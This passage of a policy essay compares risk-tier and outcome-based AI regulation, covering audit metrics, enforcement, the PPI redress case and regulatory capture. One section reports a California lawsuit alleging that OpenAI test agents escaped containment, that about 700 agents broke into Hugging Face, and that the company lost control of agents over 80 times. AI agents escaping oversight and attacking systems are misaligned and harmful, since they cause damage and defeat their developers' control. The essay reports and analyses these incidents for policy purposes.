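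Customers also try to pass responsibility to suppliers. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, told Hacker and colleagues about tenders requiring that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". Bargaining power probably determines which way responsibility moves. A hospital can demand such a promise from a small software company, but a small employer is unlikely to get one from a large AI supplier. Lawmakers can protect the weaker side by giving each firm duties that it cannot transfer by contract.

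### Choosing a favourable measure

A firm can also comply with its duty while choosing a measure that makes the result look better. Local Law 144 sets no minimum result, but American discrimination law has an informal one. Under the four-fifths rule, regulators may look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below this level. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below it, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding a required audit is a breach, but firms can also get better figures legally.

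One option is to pool data with other employers that use the same tool, which the city allows. Suppose an employer's agent shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Another employer using the same tool shortlists 400 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women. Together they shortlist 600 of 3,000 men and 550 of 3,000 women, and the ratio rises to 92%. The first employer's figures now look acceptable, although it still shortlists women at 75% of the rate for men.

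Pooling also has a legitimate use, because small samples give unreliable results. One company's audit, quoted by Fleischer-Black, warned that small samples might make its ratios "volatile or meaningless". The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios on this ground, most of them for indigenous groups. Excluding small groups is statistically reasonable, but the audits then reveal almost nothing about how the tools treat applicants from those groups.

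Gasiola and colleagues show that the definition of a harmful event can matter just as much. If a tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, the probability of harm per application is 0.1%. If it handles 5,000 applications a year and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection that year is more than 99%. A firm could truthfully report either figure. It could also collect very little data and report that it had observed no harm.

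Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, so that a firm cannot report only the most flattering estimate. Their warning concerns the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Firms in a tier system can therefore still choose favourable measurements, and they can also seek a favourable classification first.

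### Which design leaves more room

Risk tiers leave more room for arbitrage than outcome duties do, mainly for suppliers, who write the documents that determine the category. Small suppliers have the most to gain because they spread the fixed costs of compliance over fewer customers, but large suppliers are better able to exploit an unclear boundary because they have lawyers who can defend a favourable reading. A legal software company told Hacker and colleagues that smaller organisations might respond to the uncertainty by avoiding AI altogether. Vague categories could therefore also lead small firms to give up harmless products.

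Outcome duties leave less room for regulatory arbitrage by suppliers and more for arbitrage by the organisations that use AI, especially those that operate in several countries or control the records of what happened. But they make arguments about a tool's exact role less useful. Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). If an agent's scores led an employer there to reject people because of their race, the employer would gain little by saying that its managers had given more weight to experience than to the scores.

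A regulator can also correct favourable measurement more easily than favourable classification, provided that the employer has kept its records. With those records, the regulator can separate the pooled data and recalculate the ratio. But if a supplier has kept its agent out of the high-risk tier, there may never have been any logs showing how the agent chose between applicants.

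## Enforceability: what a regulator has to prove

A regulator usually acts after the event. It has to detect that something may have gone wrong, attribute the failure to a particular firm, prove that the firm broke the law, and then obtain a remedy. A regulatory design that makes one of these steps easy can make another very hard.

Suppose that in 2028 an employer's office AI agent ranks forty applicants and leaves a well-qualified woman off the shortlist because of her foreign surname. Her only evidence is a polite standard rejection email. The employer, the agent's supplier and the laboratory that trained the model each hold some of the rest.

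### Detecting the rejection

Under a tier system, the regulator can open an investigation without first identifying a victim. If the supplier marketed the agent for general office work, an inspector can ask for its test results and conformity assessment, and will soon discover if they don't exist. But even if the documents are in order, they won't show the inspector what happened to the woman with the foreign surname. If the supplier sold the agent only for scheduling, there may be little to inspect beyond a note claiming an exemption.

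A regulator can enforce an outcome duty only if somebody notices the result. A regulator that waits for complaints, as New York City's did with its hiring law, will hear of very few cases.

The employer could find the problem by checking rejected applications, but it has a reason not to. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm can plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitors its AI, but careful monitoring removes that excuse and may oblige the firm to intervene. Evidence from monitoring can also be used against the firm under several laws at once. For example, bias that a bank finds through monitoring required by its financial regulator might also prove breaches of data protection law and the AI Act.

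Some invented figures show how strong this reason can be. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent is biased, checking costs €20,000 a year, and compensating the people affected would cost €500,000. An employer that checks expects to spend €70,000, which is the €20,000 plus a tenth of €500,000. If there is only a one-in-twenty chance that anyone else would discover a bias, an employer that doesn't check expects to spend €2,500. The total cost of being caught would have to exceed €14 million for checking to be cheaper.

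A fine for failing to check can be much smaller, because an inspector can detect that failure whether or not the agent is biased. If inspectors visited one employer in ten each year, a fine of €675,000 would be enough. That would still ruin a small firm, so regulators would also need to make checking cheap and give credit to firms that report what they find. But because the fine can be smaller, an outcome duty needs a separate duty to monitor, like the one in Britain's Consumer Duty.

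### Deciding whose failure it was

Under an outcome duty, the employer is responsible for its shortlist whoever caused the fault, so the regulator does not have to prove who did. But the firm in court may not be the one that can fix the agent. Perhaps the laboratory's training data linked certain surnames with weaker careers, the supplier told the agent to favour candidates who would "fit in", and the employer left the names on the applications.

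Risk-tier law divides duties among the firms in the supply chain, so the regulator can pursue the firm that skipped a required step. But the regulator must first establish which firm was the provider, which is uncertain when the customer has changed the agent's purpose.

Responsibility is also divided among regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the split between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, and that this could delay intervention. In the surname case, a market surveillance authority could examine the agent while the AI Office examines the model inside it. A data protection authority might investigate the same ranking as unlawful processing, and an equality body might treat it as discrimination.

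Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had the power to investigate whether the social network X had dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images there, but according to Reed and colleagues, it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images.

### Proving it from one shortlist

Breaches of process duties are the easiest to prove. A regulator needs no qualitative judgement to establish whether a provider tested its system or reported an incident. Reed and colleagues observe that whether those steps made the system safer depends on how well lawmakers predicted which steps would prevent harm.

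Proving a discriminatory outcome usually takes statistics, and one vacancy seldom provides enough data. Suppose twenty men and twenty women apply, all equally qualified, and the agent shortlists five men and one woman. Random selection would produce a shortlist with at most one woman about 9% of the time, so the employer can plausibly blame chance. If the same thing happened at ten employers using the same agent, the shortlists would contain fifty men and ten women. Random selection would produce so few women less than one time in a million. No single employer has all these figures, but the supplier might, which is a good reason to give it a duty to keep and disclose them.

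EU equality law gives some help to an applicant who sues. She still has to obtain facts that suggest discrimination, but once she establishes them, the employer has to prove there was none.

### When the agent will not repeat itself

Reed and colleagues describe the precise response of a generative AI as unpredictable and irreproducible, so an investigator who gives the agent the same forty applications again may get a different shortlist. The investigator therefore cannot prove a breach by replaying the decision once, but can replay it many times.

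Suppose the investigator runs the ranking 1,000 times with the woman's real surname and 1,000 times with a common local one, changing nothing else. She makes the shortlist 300 times under her own name and 600 times under the common one. The agent is plainly biased, and a regulator enforcing a ban on discriminatory rankings should win.

The woman herself might not succeed if she had to prove that she probably missed the interview because of her surname. She missed the shortlist in 700 runs under her own name, and would have missed it in about 400 of those anyway. Her surname therefore accounts for about 300 of the 700 failures, or 43%, which is less than an even chance. Lawmakers can avoid this difficulty by defining the breach as using a biased ranking and leaving courts to consider her individual loss when they set compensation.

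To run this test, the investigator needs the version of the model that rejected her, the supplier's standing instructions, the manager's request and the applications as the agent read them. Suppliers replace models often, so within a year that version may no longer be running anywhere.

The AI Act's rules on records only partly solve this problem. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but must keep the system's logs for only six months at a minimum. Evidence that a provider followed the required process can therefore last twenty times as long as evidence of what the system did. Data protection law also gives employers a reason to delete unsuccessful applications fairly soon. To enforce outcome duties, a regulator would need records of at least a sample of decisions to be kept longer, with access limited to protect the applicants' privacy.

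### No number for acceptable risk

Even with perfect records, a regulator may not know what level of error counts as a breach. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. In aviation, by contrast, the probability that a safety-critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation.

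They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which that limit applies. Testers would then sample the system's behaviour, without needing access to its inner workings, and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. This separates the value judgement from the measurement, whereas the AI Act leaves much of both to the provider.

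This would make a breach much easier to prove where failures are easy to recognise. If the limit were one error in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 representative cases without an error to be 95% confident that the system met it. Nobody could test for one failure in a billion hours the same way. Aviation relies on a tightly documented development process as well as a numerical limit, and that process mainly shows that software meets its specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software broadly followed a specification that was dangerous.

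The proposal suits the office agent less well, because testers cannot count errors unless they agree on the right shortlist. Levy and Perl's method also measures how a system handles small random changes to its inputs, not deliberate attacks, and it relies on a statistical assumption that, as they acknowledge, does not always hold. But a narrower version could work against discrimination. A regulator could limit how much an applicant's chance of being shortlisted may change when only the surname changes, and testers could measure that without agreeing on who the best candidate was.

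### Kaplow's sums

Proof costs money, and the two designs differ in when that money is spent. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule usually costs more to create, because officials have to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, because firms must work out what it means before they act and a court must do so afterwards. His "standard" is close to what British regulators call a principle, and is not a technical standard. Which design costs less overall therefore depends heavily on the number of cases.

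The following figures are invented. A rule costs €10 million to write and €1,000 for each case, while a standard costs €2 million to write and €9,000 for each case. A "case" here includes a firm asking its lawyers what to do, as well as a prosecution. With *n* cases, the two cost the same when:

10,000,000 + 1,000*n* = 2,000,000 + 9,000*n*

This gives *n* = 1,000, and the rule is cheaper above that number of cases. If officials have to write the rule five times in a decade because the technology keeps changing, the cost of writing it rises from 10,000,000 to 50,000,000 and the threshold rises to 6,000 cases.

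| Cases in a decade | Rule written once | Rule written five times | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €10.5 million | €50.5 million | €6.5 million |
| 3,000 | €13 million | €53 million | €29 million |
| 10,000 | €20 million | €60 million | €92 million |

Many thousands of employers may use the same general-purpose agent, which favours a rule, but the agent may change every few months, which favours a standard. Regulators should therefore choose between the two for each duty. A requirement to log every shortlist should be a rule, because it applies constantly and would still make sense after most changes in technology. A standard is better suited to harms that are hard to foresee, since nobody could have written a useful rule in 2024 about agents that coordinate a break-in through a message board.

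The sums leave out several things, including precedent, which makes standards more like rules. Suppose the first 500 cases settle so many questions that each later case costs only €2,000. Then even a rule that never needs rewriting is cheaper than a standard only above 4,500 cases. Precedent may save less with AI, since a ruling about one year's agent may not settle much about the next year's.

They also leave out the harm from wrong decisions, such as missing a dangerous agent or burdening a harmless one. Kaplow's own analysis includes this harm, and separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. It also covers how firms behave before anyone sues them. A firm is more likely to comply with a rule if it can easily find out what the rule requires, whereas a standard whose meaning is settled only after the firm has acted has less influence on its behaviour. The case for rules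 is therefore strongest where a later judgment cannot undo the harm.

### Too few people to bring the cases

Kaplow's comparison assumes that someone will pay for every case. A regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. If the regulator bore all the costs per case in the example, €9 million a year would pay for 9,000 cases under the rule or 1,000 under the standard.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide. EU member states were slow even to set up their authorities. The shortage affects both risk tiers and outcome duties, but it affects outcome duties more. An inspector with legal training can check whether a conformity assessment exists, but the surname test requires engineers who can rebuild the agent and statisticians who can interpret the results.

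Risk tiers can also take up the time of a regulator's experts, as the new bank capital rules did with the FSA's credit specialists at HBOS. Disputes about classification could similarly occupy an AI authority's few engineers. National authorities would probably achieve more by sharing one laboratory than by each trying to hire the same scarce people.

### The banks' challenge of 2011

A financial regulator enforced broad duties on a very large scale in the case of payment protection insurance (PPI). PPI was supposed to cover a borrower's loan repayments after illness or job loss, but banks sold it widely to people it did not suit. The FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2018), a reply to a public request, puts the number of policies sold in Britain at between 52 and 64 million.

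According to Summer, in *Payment protection insurance*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with firms, referred the problem to the FSA in July 2008. The FSA issued measures on complaints and redress in August 2010, based partly on its broad principles. The British Bankers' Association went to court to stop them.

In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), Mr Justice Ouseley held that the FSA could rely on its principles even where it had also written detailed rules, because specific rules do not exhaust the principles and the principles may add to them. He also held that the FSA's separate statutory power to set up industry-wide redress schemes did not prevent it from acting in another way. The statutory procedure was cumbersome and did not cover breaches of the principles. The banks lost on every ground, as Fountain Court's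 *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) reports, and chose not to appeal.

The judgment changed what a regulator had to prove, because a bank could no longer defend itself just by showing that it had followed each detailed sales rule. If an AI law combined exact rules on testing with a broad duty not to discriminate, then by similar reasoning an employer could not use a completed test as a full defence.

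Brown's *Precedent set for how 'principles-based' regulation operates in practice* called the decision controversial because the FSA had applied high-level principles retrospectively to sales. The FSA successfully argued that it was using the principles to fill gaps, which had always been their purpose. The objection has some force where reasonable firms could disagree about what fairness required, but much less where a bank sold insurance to someone who could never have claimed on it.

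### £38 billion, years late

When the court ruled, Fountain Court put the cost of the FSA's measures to the industry at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. According to the FCA, firms paid £38.3 billion between January 2011 and the end of 2019. The original estimate was far too low, even though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The later one includes payments that firms might have made anyway and some refunds for undisclosed commission that followed a later court case.

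The FCA reported that customers made more than 32.4 million complaints, and that firms paid redress in over 80% of those where the customer had held a policy. Firms received 8.9 million of the complaints in the last 14 months of a two-year publicity campaign before the August 2019 deadline, so millions of people waited until the regulator advertised their right to complain. The high success rate among those who complained also suggests that many who never did were owed money.

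Car loans have followed a similar course. Many lenders let dealers set a customer's interest rate and paid them more commission for a higher one, until the FCA banned this in January 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court upheld one customer's claim about a poorly disclosed commission, under a broad statutory test of whether his relationship with the lender was unfair. The FCA then proposed an industry-wide redress scheme for loans dating back to 2007, under which some borrowers would receive compensation nearly twenty years after they signed.

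The Consumer Duty should shorten these delays, because it requires firms to look for poor outcomes themselves. But it has applied only since July 2023, and the PPI case took almost three years just to get from the ombudsman's referral to the court's judgment. The number of penalties so far is therefore a poor guide to whether the FCA can enforce the Duty.

### What money cannot repair

A refund with interest repairs most of the harm from an unsuitable insurance policy, even ten years later, and the bank usually has a record of who bought the policy and what they paid. By contrast, if six people of equal merit reach the shortlist, the rejected applicant lost a one-in-six chance of the job. A court can award her money for that chance but can't give her the career that might have followed, and ten years later the employer will probably have deleted her application.

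PPI is therefore good evidence that a regulator can enforce a broad duty against a whole industry, but only where the harm is financial and the records survive. For other harms, the regulator needs a quicker remedy, such as the stop orders available under data protection law. Reed and colleagues recount how the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for including personal data in its answers without a lawful basis, and the authority didn't have to calculate anyone's loss first.

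### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California will test how well broad duties work against an AI developer. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He is relying on two general laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Neither law was written for AI or requires the state to put OpenAI's agents in a risk tier.

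To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements about its safety practices were likely to mislead the public. For public nuisance, it must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke in, so detection and attribution are largely settled. Most of the argument will probably be about what the company knew and did beforehand.

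The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The laws are broad, but most of this evidence concerns process, such as who was monitoring the tests and how they responded to warnings.

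OpenAI holds most of those records. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on the company at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His complaint says OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. A financial supervisor could normally have asked for a list of such incidents before anything went wrong.

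In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, but it also strengthens the case that the harm was foreseeable.

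The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack would bring it to $3.5 million, and counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement could bring it into the billions. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices would probably matter more than a small fine.

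The allegations remain unproven. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), published a week after the filing, mentions no ruling.

### Making one manager answer for it

Investigators would have an easier job if one person at each firm had to know the answers. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime tries to achieve this by making named executives personally responsible for parts of the business. To penalise a manager for a firm's breach, the regulator must show that the manager was responsible for that area and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first passed a law requiring senior bankers to prove they had taken such steps, but repealed that requirement before it took effect.

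If a similar rule covered employers, the head of human resources might have to make sure somebody checked the agent's rejections. This would weaken the incentive not to monitor, because a manager whose job was to find out could not easily claim ignorance. It would also give an investigator someone to question, which matters because, according to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom found that many online platforms had failed to identify clearly who was responsible for their risk assessments.

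But it would not settle who in the supply chain was at fault. A manager could argue that relying on the supplier's tests was reasonable. The Mills Review, published by the FCA in 2026 and quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for the results of AI decisions. Personal liability might even discourage a manager from writing down bad news. The rule would therefore work best if the regulator judged managers on whether they had looked for problems, and treated them leniently if they reported what they found.

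In a complaint filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for harm to people in Florida through allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, and a chief executive may not be closely involved in the decision that led to the harm. If the law had required OpenAI to put a named executive in charge of containing its test agents, a regulator could have asked that person for evidence that they were isolated before the July test began.

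## Regulatory capture: who shapes the categories and the judgements

A regulator may decide not to act even when it can prove a breach, or firms may have weakened the rule before it took effect. Critics of risk tiers and of outcome duties call this regulatory capture, often with little evidence.

### Lobbying, expertise and capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) say in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen when legislators write a law or when officials apply it.

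Most contact between firms and officials is lobbying, consultation or the use of industry expertise, not regulatory capture. Suppose officials plan to make suppliers of AI office agents log every action for ten years. A supplier that objects because it would have to store billions of useless calendar entries is lobbying. If the officials invite everyone affected to comment, they are consulting. If they check the supplier's figures, find them correct and limit the duty to decisions about people, they have relied on industry expertise and probably written a better rule. It starts to look like capture if suppliers knowingly make misleading claims, officials keep accepting them unchecked, and the people the agents make decisions about end up with less protection.

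According to Carpenter and Moss, a critic who wants to prove capture must set out a view of the public interest that others could challenge, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Evidence that an industry had a motive or benefited is not enough to show regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have survived because the public supported them, or because American laws are hard to change.

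The public interest is the hardest part of the test. Engstrom (2013) notes that every claim of capture depends on a judgement about what policy would have served the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose of the statute could be the yardstick. That only partly helps with the AI Act, which is meant both to protect people's rights and to support innovation. Wallach, quoted in Democracy Journal, calls the scholarly definition "exceptionally demanding". Baxter prefers to look for heavily disproportionate influence by one group that improperly disadvantages or excludes others. Such influence is easier to observe, since one can count who attended the meetings, but somebody still has to decide what is improper. Baxter's definition is useful as a warning sign, but an accusation of capture should meet the stricter test.

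Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it would be better to abolish the regulation or start again. Older theories were mainly about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more plausible recent cases are "corrosive", in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced.

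### Shared interests and shared assumptions

Officials may favour an industry because they hope to work in it, because it funds the politicians they answer to, or because it threatens to sue. They may also come to think as the industry does, which James Kwak calls "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. An official who meets a laboratory's engineers every week might start to treat a good test score as proof of safety because the engineers do.

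Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms deliberately shaped the officials' outlook for their own benefit and doing so harmed the public. That is a fair standard for blaming firms, but it is too narrow for designing safeguards, because the FSA's faith in bank managers was just as harmful whether or not the banks had encouraged it.

### Where each design is exposed

Firms gain most from influencing a tier system while officials are writing the lists, exemptions, thresholds and technical standards, because changing one phrase can exempt a class of products from the system's duties. In 2004, American regulators let banks leave conduits out of their risk-weighted assets, which helped every bank that sponsored one. Such benefits show why firms would send their best lawyers to discussions of the rules, but don't by themselves prove capture. Outsiders can at least read the resulting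 text and compare it with earlier drafts, though few have the time or knowledge.

An outcome duty gives lobbyists less to contest at the drafting stage, because it is hard to argue publicly against good outcomes for customers. The influence comes later, in what Black calls "regulatory conversations" about what a principle means. Consultants and advisers can play a key part in these conversations, but consumers rarely do. A supplier might discuss its office agent with the supervisor a dozen times a year. A rejected applicant would not take part in those discussions, and would never learn that the supervisor had accepted a check of ten rankings as sufficient.

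The two kinds of exposure overlap. The provider of a high-risk system still has to persuade somebody that its remaining risk is "acceptable", and trade bodies wrote some of the guidance that the FSA confirmed under its principles. But concessions in a tier system usually apply to everyone and leave a public record, whereas a regulator enforcing an outcome duty may make a concession to one firm without any public record.

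### Political pressure on the FSA

Supervision can become lighter without any change to the rules. Lord Turner told MPs in 2009 that the political pressure on the FSA had been to be less intrusive, not to look harder at banks' business models. In a 2005 speech, for example, Prime Minister Tony Blair said that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to efficient business.

London's rivalry with New York added to the pressure. The FSA's founding statute required it to consider Britain's competitive position. In 2007 a report commissioned by New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing financial business to London, and cited the FSA's principles as a model. Politicians in each city could therefore tell their regulators that the other city was easier on banks.

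This is good evidence of political pressure but not of capture. Turner had a reason to spread the blame, and his account does not show that banks prompted what the politicians said. The episode does support the claim that outcome duties are vulnerable to pressure when supervisors judge whether firms have met them. The FSA could make supervision lighter without rewriting any of its eleven principles, whereas a government that wanted to lower a fixed capital ratio would have had to publish the change.

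### Two supervisors at the same banks

American banking offers a better test of how much judgements vary. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under a policy that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining many healthy banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5.

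*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The supervisors took turns examining each bank on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank could not choose a lenient examiner when it was in trouble. Federal supervisors were clearly stricter.

| Rating changes | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
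|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the rating for a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

Banks that federal supervisors had rated more harshly than state supervisors were more likely to get into severe difficulty later. When this gap was one standard deviation larger, the likelihood of severe difficulty was 40% higher. Bank failures were also more common in the states with the most lenient supervisors. A stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate, and these findings are correlations, because states did not get lenient supervisors at random. But they suggest that leniency delayed action on real problems.

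In the 2012 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues listed capture by the industry among the possible causes of state supervisors' leniency. By 2013 they put more weight on the supervisors' concern for the local economy, especially unemployment, and their shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the claim that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

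The study is strong evidence that supervisors with different incentives can apply the same standard very differently. It does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because a supervisor who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs is serving one view of the public interest, though perhaps a short-sighted one. A national AI authority might be similarly tempted to go easy on its country's only large AI company.

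### Who writes Europe's AI codes and standards

Concern about capture in AI policy predates most of the rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss) and thirteen mentioned advocacy. The experts mostly feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none. The study records where informed people expected capture to occur, but doesn't test whether it had occurred.

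The AI Act has since given companies more to influence, because it leaves much of the detail to technical standards and a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European standards committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry involvement in standard-setting, together with the discretion the Act gives providers, could weaken the limits on agents. Yet the committee needs people who know how to build and test these systems, and most of them work for companies. The 55% figure is a warning sign of the kind Baxter describes. To show capture, a critic would have to identify a protection that the committee weakened and trace the change to company members.

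Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with about a thousand participants. Campaigners complained that model providers also had separate workshops with these experts. The workshops were defensible, since the providers knew most about their own testing and the code would achieve little if they did not sign it. But the need for their signatures also gave them bargaining power that no civil society group had. Meta's refusal to sign in July 2025 showed that the risk of losing a signature was real.

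The 2026 postponement of the high-risk duties is the clearest case of firms getting much of what they asked for. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly called for a two-year pause. Legislators then postponed the duties by 16 months for providers of systems for listed uses.

It is much less clear that the delay was against the public interest, or that the companies caused it. Enforcing the duties before the standards were ready would have left firms unsure how to comply. The European Parliament also voted for the change, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone. On present evidence this was successful lobbying. The case for capture would be stronger if companies on the standards committee had deliberately slowed its work and then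 cited the missing standards as a reason for delay, but there is no good evidence that they did.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge

Some AI companies are asking for more regulation, which raises the older worry that regulation will keep out competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading laboratory, proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the laboratories, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under the plan, laboratories would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei also suggests letting the government block training or releases.

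David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that its fixed costs would be manageable for large laboratories, especially those with a single family of models, but unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $30 million a year, a laboratory with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 60%.

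An obvious answer is to exempt small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should create fewer hurdles for those not working at the frontier. The dispute is then about where to set the threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because any fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, which much smaller companies could afford. But raising the threshold would also exempt more capable models. VandeHei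 and Allen report that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly those that users can download and strip of safeguards.

Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, in reply to an investor who had criticised him on Sacks's podcast. Amodei wrote that equating regulation with capture and concentrated power was "overly simplified", and that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Parts of the plan would limit Anthropic, which the government could order to stop training a model. But a slowdown that applied to everyone might help whichever company was ahead.

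Other critics focus on Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, suggests that regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. These are good reasons to read the proposals carefully, but Carpenter and Moss reject motive as proof. If motive were enough, one could also dismiss Sacks's objections because venture capitalists profit from start-ups.

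No law had followed by early December 2026, so Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is better read as a prediction, which people could check against the text of any law that passes. It would look right if the law burdened small companies more than the danger of their models justified, and if Anthropic had pressed for those provisions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability is closer to an outcome duty and would avoid the fight over thresholds. Courts also hear both sides and publish their reasons, so they are harder to influence in private than a supervisor. But they usually become involved only after the harm has happened.

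### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a form of private supervision under an accord with the White House. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and have set dates in January for internal control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

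An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to upset that company. The company can choose a lenient auditor, narrow the scope of the audit, or switch auditors the next year. It may also withhold the results, as some employers reportedly did under New York's hiring law.

Supporters can fairly reply that companies have always hired their own financial auditors, and that an outside auditor will see more than the public does now. But in the United States a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the law limits how long one partner can lead an audit. A nonbinding accord cannot by itself give anyone the power to inspect auditors or enforce such limits. A law could require the companies to pay for the audits but have a regulator choose the auditors, set the scope of their work and receive their reports directly.

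Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the laboratories has a different weakness. The evaluators would see far more than a visiting auditor, but they would spend every day with the people they were assessing and might come to share their assumptions.

### Remedies

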